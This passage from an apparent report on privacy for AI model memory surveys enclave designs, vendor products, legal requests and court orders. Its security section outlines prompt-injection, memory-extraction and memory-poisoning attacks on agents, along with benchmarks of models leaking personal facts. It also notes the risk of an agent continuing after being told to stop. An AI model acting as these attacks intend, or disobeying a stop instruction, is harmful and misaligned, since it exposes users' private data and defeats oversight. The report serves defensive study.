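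1. The user's device sends the question, a secret from which the enclave derives the encryption keys, and a counter that goes up with each request. The counter lets the enclave detect whether the operator has put back an older copy of the store, which might contain something the user has deleted.
2. A language model in an enclave turns the question into filters, in this case the clinic as the sender and last week as the date.
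3. The enclave applies the filters to a small map of people, dates, projects and types of source, which fits in its own memory. The map contains none of the text.
4. It ranks the remaining entries using compressed numerical summaries of their meaning. It then makes a fixed fetch from the disk, set at 200 full summaries in the tests, to rank them more precisely.
5. It makes a second fixed fetch, for the text of the best ten, and the language model writes the answer.

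The operator would see an extra round of reading, so the filters have to leave enough candidates the first time. If they leave too few, the enclave loosens them before it reads anything.

Maintenance poses the same risk. If the system scanned the disk to remove old entries or reorganise its index, the operator could see when it did so and connect it with what the user had just done. Opal instead expires old entries and corrects the index using the unrelated records that every oblivious read already brings into the enclave. Kaviani and colleagues call this oblivious dreaming. After every five new items, the system also summarises recent ones and stores the summary like any other memory.

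This kind of expiry manages space but does not guarantee deletion. Opal is designed to keep entries for about a year, but retrieving an entry extends that period, so a diagnosis retrieved for many answers could stay indefinitely. An expired entry also remains on the disk, encrypted, until a later request happens to bring it into the enclave.

### What Opal achieves and leaves out

Kaviani and colleagues tested Opal on a made-up year of one person's life, with about 190,000 emails, messages, documents, notes and meetings. With a Google model, it retrieved the information needed for a correct answer 60.5% of the time, 13 percentage points more often than a search based only on similarity of meaning. The filters helped most with questions about a particular person or date. Graphiti, a memory system that doesn't hide its reads, scored 56.9%, so hiding them didn't reduce accuracy in this test.

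Opal took an average of 2.32 seconds per question, compared with 1.48 for the same system without the protections and 6.78 for one that loaded the whole encrypted store. Opal handled 29 times as many operations per second as the system that loaded everything, and one enclave could serve 1,932 users instead of 67. That comparison favors Opal, because reading the whole store for each question is about the least efficient way to hide the access pattern. The increase from 1.48 to 2.32 seconds is a better guide to what users would notice. Kaviani and colleagues estimate that computing and storage for a million users would cost $1.4 million a year, or $5.2 million with the language models included. At about $5 per user a year, cost alone is a weak reason not to offer private memory.

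In a three-year replay, Opal's accuracy was 7.3 points lower than if it had kept every entry. Deleting old entries to limit storage to about a year accounted for 5.9 of those points. Hiding the maintenance left the index less tidy, which accounted for the other 1.4.

The paper proves that the operator learns nothing from the stored data or the pattern of reads beyond a short list of permitted facts. The operator can tell which user is connecting, when, and whether the user is asking or saving something. The proof assumes that nobody can see inside the enclave. It doesn't cover physical tampering, faulty attestation, an operator that refuses to provide the service, or attacks that infer secrets from the chip's timing, power use or shared memory. After a crash, the user may lose recent changes.

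A major AI provider has evaluated Opal and is considering using its techniques for millions of users. Kaviani and colleagues don't name the provider, though two of them work at Google DeepMind.

### In use, in testing and announced

Apple has run Private Cloud Compute since 2024 for requests that its devices can't handle alone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists stateless computation as one of five core requirements, meaning the servers keep nothing about the user after answering. The system therefore protects requests but has no memory on the server, so the device has to supply any personal context each time. In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it planned to add the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview.

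Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, also started without memory. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the system discards data when a session ends and gives administrators no access, even in emergencies. Relays run by other companies hide the user's IP address. At that stage, outside experts could compare software fingerprints with a public list but couldn't yet inspect the attestation evidence. A review by the security firm NCC Group found that timing differences in the relay could, under certain conditions, reveal a user's identity. Google rated the risk as low because the signal is hard to pick out among so many users' traffic, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

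*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Incognito Chat, a text-only way to talk to Meta's assistant. Meta uses Private Processing for Incognito Chat and in WhatsApp. Marlinspike runs a smaller service called Confer and told an interviewer that only its users can read their chats.

In September 2026, Google and Meta both announced AI systems that would have persistent memory. *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a persistent store that would be available across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Google would keep the store encrypted on its servers and that only users' devices would hold the keys. Google published a record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, but it described the uses of the new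 memory as possibilities, not available features.

According to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026), Meta's system for the glasses encrypts stored information with a key from the user before the information leaves the enclave. Unlike Opal, Meta runs the database and the search inside the enclave. This limits what the pattern of disk reads reveals, but it requires enough protected memory to handle large histories.

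OpenAI and Anthropic are focusing on business customers. On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which isolates customers' data while the model runs, with a small group of customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes it as an alpha version with no published price. The same article reports that Anthropic announced enterprise safeguards in September, for gradual release that autumn. Under these safeguards, customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts with their own keys. Anthropic has also published a design for running models in enclaves.

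These business products don't protect the memories of someone with a personal ChatGPT or Claude account. They may not protect employees from their employers either, because a company that buys one holds the encryption keys and can read whatever its staff told the assistant.

### Who could still get in

Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine, and the operator usually has it. Trail of Bits warns that AMD's enclave technology doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have recently published such attacks on both AMD and Intel chips. dkg argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that the technology's security is unreliable, particularly against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. Known vulnerabilities can also persist. Unmitigated Risk's history of the technology records that in 2022, attestation still classed vulnerable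 machines as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the problem.

Companies reply that they don't rely on the chip alone. Apple keeps a public record of the hardware in its Google-hosted system so that nobody can secretly add a modified machine. Apple, Google and Meta also try to keep attackers from targeting one person's requests. If an attacker can't tell which server will handle a particular user's requests, breaking into one machine exposes only the requests that happen to arrive there.

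Persistent memory may weaken that last defence. A server can answer a single request without identifying the user, but to use a memory it has to find the same person's store every time. Even if the store has only a random label, the operator can link all the requests that use it. Meta says its design for the glasses prevents attackers from targeting one user's stored data without trying to break the whole system. Opal isn't designed to hide which user is connecting.

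Users also have to trust the chip maker. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that an enclave separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. This helps most when the two companies have different interests and answer to different governments. Google's system does part of the work on Google's own AI chips, with a security chip that Google also designed, so users still depend on Google for that part. Apple requires approval from at least two independent vendors' security hardware for components that could leak user data, so one dishonest or hacked vendor wouldn't be enough to expose it.

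An operator can also change the code, by choice or on a government's order. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because devices will accept a new version that copies memories once the operator publishes its fingerprint. Apple's devices, for example, accept any server software that Apple has approved. But the new version would appear in the public log, where researchers could find it. The log is much more useful if researchers can rebuild the software from its source and confirm that the fingerprints match, which Trail of Bits found was still difficult with Meta's system. The operator usually writes the app that performs the checks, so researchers also need to watch for app updates that weaken them.

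User-held keys slow down this kind of change. To search every Opal store for people with diabetes, an operator would need users' devices to accept the new code, and would then have to wait for each user to connect and supply a key. It could not read the stores of people who had stopped using the assistant. In the Dutch registers, by contrast, officials could go through every card as soon as someone gave the order.

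The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that enclaves belong in private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether enclaves on company servers solve the problem, though they are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the device. The EFF also wants AI to stay out of encrypted conversations unless users opt in, and wants it to be easy to switch off.

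This criticism is strongest for WhatsApp, where Meta already could not read messages between two people, so sending them to an enclave adds a new place where they could leak. For an assistant that now keeps readable chats on ordinary servers, moving its memory into enclaves would prevent most of the people and systems that can read it from doing so. That would be a large improvement on current practice, but designers should still keep the most sensitive memories on the device where possible.

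### Privacy and monitoring for misuse

AI companies may also want to read chats to catch people who use their models to cause harm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some serious risks become visible only across many interactions. Someone might test the safeguards repeatedly, spread a plan over several accounts or present an attack as routine research. An AI agent might also keep working after its user has told it to stop. A system that forgets each request, or can't read any of them, would miss these patterns.

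Marlinspike thinks this reasoning leads to the largest and most efficient system of mass surveillance in history. As he describes it, companies score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst cases to human reviewers. He would rather monitor the models than the users. Laboratories would train small models that each detect one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general-purpose models for dangerous tendencies.

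His proposal could catch an agent that ignores instructions, which is one of OpenAI's examples, and the detectors could run inside an enclave. It seems less likely to catch a person who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. A model that answers each question honestly may show no bad tendency, and the danger becomes visible only when a person or a program compares the user's questions over time.

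OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026 and was then testing with early business customers. Automated systems examine related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the systems find a problem, OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the content in an appeal. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI still keeps for staff to review and report. Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues more generally in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and enclaves can improve both safety and privacy.

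Keeping the operator from reading the memory would stop employees from browsing chats, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning something dangerous, and a detector flags all of them along with one in every 1,000 innocent users. About 99% of the people it flags will be innocent. A human reviewer who could read the chats would clear most of these people quickly. Without that access, the company has to ignore weak signals, restrict innocent people or ask them to open their chats to prove their innocence. A business can assign staff to handle such appeals, but an individual may feel forced to hand over the conversations the system was protecting.

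Automated monitoring is also a form of attribute search. A program that scans every memory for signs of a planned attack and reports the matching accounts could also look for signs of an illness, a religion or an abortion if someone changed its list of categories. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the program runs where the text is readable. A designer who includes such monitoring should therefore put the list of categories in the attested code and publish every change to it, so that nobody can search for a new kind of person without changing the code publicly. Each report should be limited to a category and a severity.

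## Keeping apps and attackers from drawing the memory out

Encryption and enclaves stop people from reading the memory directly, but the assistant still has to read it to answer questions. Anyone who can influence what the assistant writes or does may get the contents without breaking the encryption. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) describes such a case, in which researchers used weaker AI models to recover passwords and hidden reasoning from encrypted text blocks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

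The simplest approach is to take over an account, since the assistant can't tell a thief from the user.

An attacker without access to the user's account can still put hostile text where the assistant will read it. The model receives the user's request, the retrieved memories and any email or web page as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in the email for an instruction from the user. Researchers call this prompt injection. Sometimes a plausible request is enough to extract data. In tests by the security company Varonis, summarised in the newsletter tl;dr sec, an email agent that ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 sent made-up passwords and customer records to outsiders whose messages looked like ordinary work requests, though it detected two attacks that were more technical.

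A connected app exchanges messages with the assistant, so it can request more information than the task requires or send hostile text in its replies.

The last route is through a supplier. Many assistants use models that another company hosts, and the prompts they send there include the retrieved memories. A break-in at that company exposes those memories even if the assistant makes no mistakes.

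### Extracting memories

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attack called MEXTRA on two research agents, one that answers clinicians' questions about health records and one that shops on a simulated website. Each used GPT-4o and had 200 past requests in memory. The attacker could only send requests, like any other user. With 30 automatically written prompts, the attack recovered 50 of the stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

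For each prompt, the agents retrieved only the three or four most similar records. The attack obtained 50 of the 55 records that the health agent retrieved, so the retrieval limit protected the rest, rather than the model withholding records. The health agent originally compared requests letter by letter, and when the researchers made it compare them by meaning instead, the attack obtained only 20 records.

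Neither agent was a commercial product, and each kept all its records in one shared memory, so a stranger could reach other people's requests. Keeping a separate memory for each account should prevent this, unless the attacker gets into the account.

Keeping memories separate doesn't stop a malicious tool that the user has connected. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), such a tool influences what the assistant remembers, and that influence lasts into later sessions, when the tool can collect more. The attack recovered up to 80% of records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47% with 20 triggers. When users had authorised the tool through a login, the attacker could also link the records to their identities.

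### Planting memories

An attacker can also add false memories that change what the assistant does later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard to detect because the assistant might read a hostile web page one day and act on the resulting memory weeks later, in a conversation about something else. Software that checks one conversation at a time can't connect the two events.

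Lin, Hao and colleagues review attacks that need different amounts of access. AgentPoison requires the ability to write to the agent's stored records, and it succeeded over 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. MINJA needs only ordinary requests to the agent, and eTAMP needs only a web page that the agent happens to visit. These are research attacks, and Lin, Hao and colleagues caution that the commercial systems they list as examples have vulnerable designs but were not necessarily attacked.

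Some success rates also cover only one step of an attack. One study in the survey separately measures how often the agent stores a planted memory and how often a stored one takes effect. If both rates were 60%, the whole attack would work only 36% of the time.

*Is it my preference?* (2026) tested an attack that plants memories through social interaction, using newer models with a memory system called Hindsight. The attack got agents to leak private information in 50% to 74% of attempts, depending on the model, with rates of 50% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of the three attacks used for comparison never worked on Luna or Terra, so a model that resists known attacks may still fail against a new one.

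Removing the planted memory may not undo the damage. Lin, Hao and colleagues cite a study of agents that learn new procedures from old ones. Deleting the harmful procedures restored little of the agents' lost performance. Also deleting everything derived from them restored more, but not all.

### Where a fact belongs

An assistant can also reveal a fact to the wrong person without any attack, by misjudging what belongs in a message. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity can be used to define this mistake. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains that, under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the roles of the people involved, the purpose and the norms that apply, rather than on a division of facts into public and private.

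A specialist treating the nurse with ulcerative colitis may tell the nurse's family doctor about the illness, but a colleague who overheard it shouldn't pass it on. The nurse's landlord has no reason to know. The employer may need to know about it to adjust the nurse's shifts, but shouldn't use it to decide on a promotion. A rule that blocked all health information would keep the diagnosis from the landlord, but also from the specialist.

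*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make these distinctions. The researchers created 10 fictional people with an average of 147 personal facts and 45 tasks each, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. GPT-5 played people with three different attitudes to privacy and judged which facts each task required and which were inappropriate to share. The researchers scored only the facts on which all three agreed. Each model then wrote five messages per task with all the person's memories in its prompt.

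The first column of numbers below shows the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, across all tasks and five attempts. The second shows the average share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
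| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 58% |

With one attempt per task, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of someone's facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, so it didn't leak a quarter of them in every message. The cumulative figure is still more useful for a memory that lasts for years, because small risks add up. If a fact has an independent 1% chance of leaking in each message, it has a 33% chance of leaking at least once in 40 messages.

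The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because models then tended to share everything or nothing.

GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since its own judgements determined the right answers. All the models in the table are from 2025 or earlier, and later work shows that training can change the results in either direction. In *It Takes Two* (2026), further training reduced a small Qwen model's leakage on this test from about 26% to under 5% after 48 tasks. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful can make it share memories where they don't belong. *BenchPreS*, which tests messages to third parties, similarly found that models that follow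 users' stored preferences more closely also apply them more often where they are inappropriate. Designers therefore need to repeat such tests whenever the model changes.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested replies to the user rather than messages to other people. Each of 18 models received 200 questions along with memories from unrelated parts of the user's life, and answered each question three times. For the median model, an irrelevant memory distorted at least one of the three answers on 53% of the questions. The rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. On another 200 questions, where the user's beliefs or identity shouldn't have affected the answer, the median failure rate was 97.8%.

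These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversations, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures. An irrelevant fact in a private reply is also less harmful than one in a letter to a landlord, unless the user forwards the reply or someone else can see the screen.

### Limiting what the assistant can reach

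A designer can start by dividing the memory into separate stores for health, work and family. When the nurse wants help answering a manager's email, the software opens only the work store. Hostile text in that email can't extract a diagnosis that the model never received. Sorting memories by topic isn't enough if the model can open every store. Some tasks, such as planning meals around night shifts, need both the work and health stores.

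Access by task is more precise. The software gives each kind of task a list of the facts it may use, so a flight booking can use the nurse's seat preference but not the reason for it. Lin, Hao and colleagues add that each search should cover only the memories that the person or program behind the request is allowed to see.

Letting the software pick the memories that seem relevant would be easier than using lists. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two such filters. One kept only memories similar enough in meaning to the question, and the other had a separate language model choose the memories. The table gives average failure rates. The last column covers questions that the assistant needed its memory to answer.

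| Filter | Irrelevant memories distort the answer | User's beliefs distort the answer | Useful memories missing from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 88% | about 20% |
| Strict similarity threshold | 0% | 14% | 97% |
| Language model chooses | 31% | Nearly unchanged | 27% |

The strict threshold prevented leaks mostly by making the memory useless. The language model kept most of the memory's benefit but let through more than half of the leaks. Neither filter checks whether the app has permission to see a fact. If an app asks about someone's digestion, facts about bowel disease will look relevant whether or not the app should have them.

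To prevent this, a small trusted component can decide what an app receives, based on the user's task and not on anything the app sends. In AirGapAgent, a research design, one model selects the facts needed for the task, before the outside party can influence the choice. A second model talks to the outside party and has only those facts, so an attacker who takes complete control of the second model can't get anything else. The trusted component could also keep DP-MemView's ledger, to limit what repeated answers reveal. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) likewise puts the check before memory enters the prompt, and makes the check independent of the model.

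The first model can still select too much, and the *CIMemories* results suggest it often would. Fixed lists for common tasks would leave fewer of these decisions to a model.

The same component can make it harder to plant memories. If it labels every memory with its source, it can refuse to store a sentence from a web page as the user's own wish. It can also remove everything that came from a source that later turns out to be malicious.

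Another defence is to ask the user to confirm before any memory leaves the assistant. The request should show the recipient and the exact text. Ordinary software should display the request, because a model under an attacker's influence could misdescribe the message. With such a preview, a user might have caught the home address that leaked in Gemini's test emails. But users will stop reading requests that appear too often, so the software could ask only when the recipient or the kind of fact is new.

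For sensitive categories, the assistant can also require the user to log in again, for example with a fingerprint, before it opens the store or exports the memory. This is the main protection against someone who has stolen a password or picked up an unlocked phone. It does little against hostile text that arrives while the store is open, so the software should lock the store again after each task.

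### Fake secrets in two million prompts

None of these defences stops the company that hosts the model from seeing the memories in a prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published in November, reports a test of how well such companies protect the prompts they receive. Moore is the chief research officer of Dragos, an industrial security company. The Dragos team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt contained unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, so if anyone used a link or key, the team could tell which prompt it had come from.

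The test revealed break-ins at three companies that host models. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys within hours. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the same systems handled both.

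In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests used a "zero data retention" setting, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). Under this setting, the host doesn't routinely store prompts after processing them, but an intruder can copy a prompt while the server is handling it.

Other leaks didn't require a break-in. In one marketplace, where the lowest bidder handles each request, sellers could turn on logging to read and keep customers' prompts. The sellers seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems fetched links from more than half of the prompts its models received, including about two-thirds of those sent with settings against data collection or retention. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later explained that its security monitoring had recorded links from some requests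 and opened some of them automatically. It turned this off for the routes it had identified and reported finding no other disclosure of prompts to outsiders.

OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many hosts. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes how it responded by removing three hosts and withdrawing zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which gives access to one model at one host. Some of these withdrawals were only a precaution, and the test found no breach of OpenRouter itself. Miller reports that the three hosts were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, the enclave provider that had left a server in bypass mode.

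The test is most relevant to assistants whose developers rent models through intermediaries. It didn't examine the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The number of leaks it found is a minimum, because Dragos could detect people and programs only if they used a link or key, and would have missed anyone who only copied a medical history.

Developers can reduce the risk by sending prompts directly to a host they have chosen, since every intermediary can read the whole prompt. They can also run a similar test themselves, as Dragos recommends. For example, they could create fictional users whose memories each contain an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would reveal a leak, though only after it had happened.

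## Law, court orders and changes of purpose

The intruders in Dragos's test broke the law when they copied prompts, but much of what users might fear from a stored profile can happen legally. An operator can change its terms, sell the company or start using people's chats to choose ads, and a court can order the operator to keep conversations that users have deleted. Law is the only protection that can forbid a use of information somebody already has. For example, a discrimination law can stop an employer who knows about the nurse's ulcerative colitis from refusing a promotion because of it, which encryption can't do.

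### New purposes inside the company

The clearest recent change of purpose is in advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and ads they saw. It excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea, and promised not to base ads on subjects such as health, religion and politics. The change applied to conversations, which are also the source of an assistant's memories.

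OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American users on the free and cheapest paid plans. It matched ads to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, and promised that advertisers would not see anyone's chats or memories. An advertiser can still learn something from a click, because a person who clicks on an ad aimed at new parents probably has a baby. *State Attorneys General Launch Investigation Into OpenAI* (Mitchell, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that several state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June over its advertising policies and its handling of health data.

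Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats by default. It then asked every personal user to choose whether to allow training, with the switch set to on, and extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. The change covered new and resumed chats. Personal accounts had no persistent memory at the time, so the question of training on memories did not yet arise.

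A company can also lengthen retention without offering a choice. Lawfare reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for all data sent to its Mythos and Fable models, to help it defend against new kinds of attack. That data would include any memories an assistant had put in the prompt.

Operators often treat acceptance of their terms as consent. In July 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had agreed to the alleged disclosure of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). Another proposed class action, described in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, alleges that outside contractors read conversations without users' consent. If courts accept OpenAI's argument, a privacy policy that few people read could authorise a wide range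 of disclosures.

The sale of a company can transfer all its users' stored memories to a new owner at once. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a merger or bankruptcy, with no exception for memories. In December 2025 Meta bought Limitless, which made a pendant that recorded and summarised its wearers' conversations. This left people who had trusted a small start-up with their recordings dependent on a company that sells advertising.

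Courts have not yet had to decide what happens to a large assistant's memory in a bankruptcy, but 23andMe's bankruptcy raised a similar question about genetic data. After the company filed in March 2025, more than two dozen states sued to stop it selling DNA data without the customers' consent. In June, a judge approved the sale to a non-profit that was led by the company's co-founder and had promised to keep the existing privacy policy. Under American bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal data would breach the company's privacy policy, an independent ombudsman has to advise the court before a judge can approve it. This gives users some protection, but little if the policy already permits the sale.

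### What governments ask for, and how often

American police use different legal tools for different data. A search warrant requires them to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, while a subpoena usually requires much less justification. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally requires a warrant for the contents of stored messages. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and answers clearly count as contents, even though the other party is a machine.

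OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires a warrant or equivalent for content, but accepts a subpoena for details such as a name, email address or payment record. Microsoft applies the same rule. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention memories, but a memory that summarizes what someone typed should need a warrant for the same reason as the original text.

The table gives the published counts. The last column shows accounts whose content OpenAI disclosed and, for Anthropic, accounts covered by the requests.

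| Operator and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Content requests that produced data | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

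The latest OpenAI figures come from the company's *Trust & transparency* page, which also lists 28 emergency requests. OpenAI's policy allows it to answer such requests without a warrant if it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

These numbers are tiny for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. Pfefferkorn expects the growth to continue, because agencies learn from one another what data each company can supply. The argument in Pfefferkorn (2025), *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, is that if companies keep data, agencies will ask for it.

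The table excludes national security demands. The government lets companies report these demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reports between 0 and 99 for the whole of 2024, so either company may have received none.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about a demand for their data unless the law forbids it. A secrecy order can forbid it for months or longer, and then only the company can object. Police can also make a company preserve an account's data while they seek a warrant. OpenAI's policy is to keep the data for 90 days, with an extension of another 90, and it may not tell the user. Someone who deletes a memory during that time may not know that a copy remains. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts.

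The rules for foreign governments requesting user data depend on where the user lives. An Irish company provides ChatGPT in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires an order authorised under Irish law. Police from other countries normally have to go through Irish channels. For most other users, OpenAI's American company may accept a foreign order directly if the order would bind a company in the country that issued it and is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the government must use a treaty or a similar procedure. American authorities may still be able to obtain data stored in Europe, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 can require US companies to produce data they control abroad.

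### One account, or everyone who fits

In the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, investigators had good reason to suspect someone they could not yet identify. An undercover Homeland Security Investigations agent had been chatting with the administrator of several websites for child abuse material, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. A federal court in Maine then issued a warrant for the account that had produced those exchanges, including its other conversations, names, addresses and payment data. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*.

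In a later case, the FBI already knew the suspect's name. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* describes a warrant for the prompts of a man accused of making more than 200 sexual videos of a woman he knew. Each of the two warrants concerned one person. OpenAI's counts suggest that most demands for user data do too, because the 62 content requests it answered in late 2025 produced data from only 84 accounts. The 2026 figures don't yet allow the same check.

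Pfefferkorn thinks the Maine warrant was properly limited, because two people are very unlikely to have typed the same prompt and received the same long answers. But if OpenAI could find one account by its text, it could probably find the account of every user who typed a given phrase. Police already demand this kind of search from search engines. EFF describes keyword warrants for anyone who searched for a phrase, and geofence warrants for anyone whose phone was near a certain place. These are called reverse warrants, because police start with a database and search it for a suspect. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received.

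Memory would let police make a third kind of demand, for every user with a particular trait, such as being pregnant or in the country illegally, as well as for every user who typed particular words. A keyword search for "pregnant" would pick up midwives and novelists and miss pregnant people who used other words. A search of automatic summaries would still make mistakes, but the assistant would already have done much of the sorting. OpenAI requires a demand to "unambiguously identify" the accounts, which is an obstacle to such searches, but this is a company policy that it can change.

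In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that obtaining phone location records through a geofence warrant was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Police investigating a robbery had ordered Google to identify phones within 150 metres of a credit union, and eventually obtained three names. The government had argued from the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, accepting an app's terms did not give up Fourth Amendment protection.

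The Court did not decide whether such a warrant can ever be valid, or how its ruling applies to demands for data on everyone who entered a particular search term. According to NC Criminal Law, the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital records. A weaker doctrine would help users of AI assistants, whose chats reveal more than their movements do. But lower courts read the previous major ruling narrowly, and Pfefferkorn expects years of litigation over how *Chatrie* applies to AI. Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, notes that police could argue people have no privacy in chats that a company uses for training. A user's training setting could therefore affect their constitutional protection.

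Google had already moved location history from its servers to users' phones, so a similar warrant would now find nothing, as Justice Alito pointed out in dissent. The same would be true of a warrant served on an AI operator that can't read its users' memories.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest known intervention in chatbot records came from a private lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training models on its articles, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs suspected that people who had used ChatGPT to obtain copies of articles might be deleting the evidence.

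On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", whether a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

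According to Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as developers using OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. The Enterprise and Edu plans were exempt, as were customers with zero retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. The order names output logs and does not mention memories, but if ChatGPT repeated a memory in an answer, the log of that answer would contain it.

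The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside. The agreement made an exception for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Lightcap describes the remaining data as coming from April to September 2025. Some of it predates the order, probably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some of April's deletions were still pending in May. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data, and that it was not giving the data to anyone at that time.

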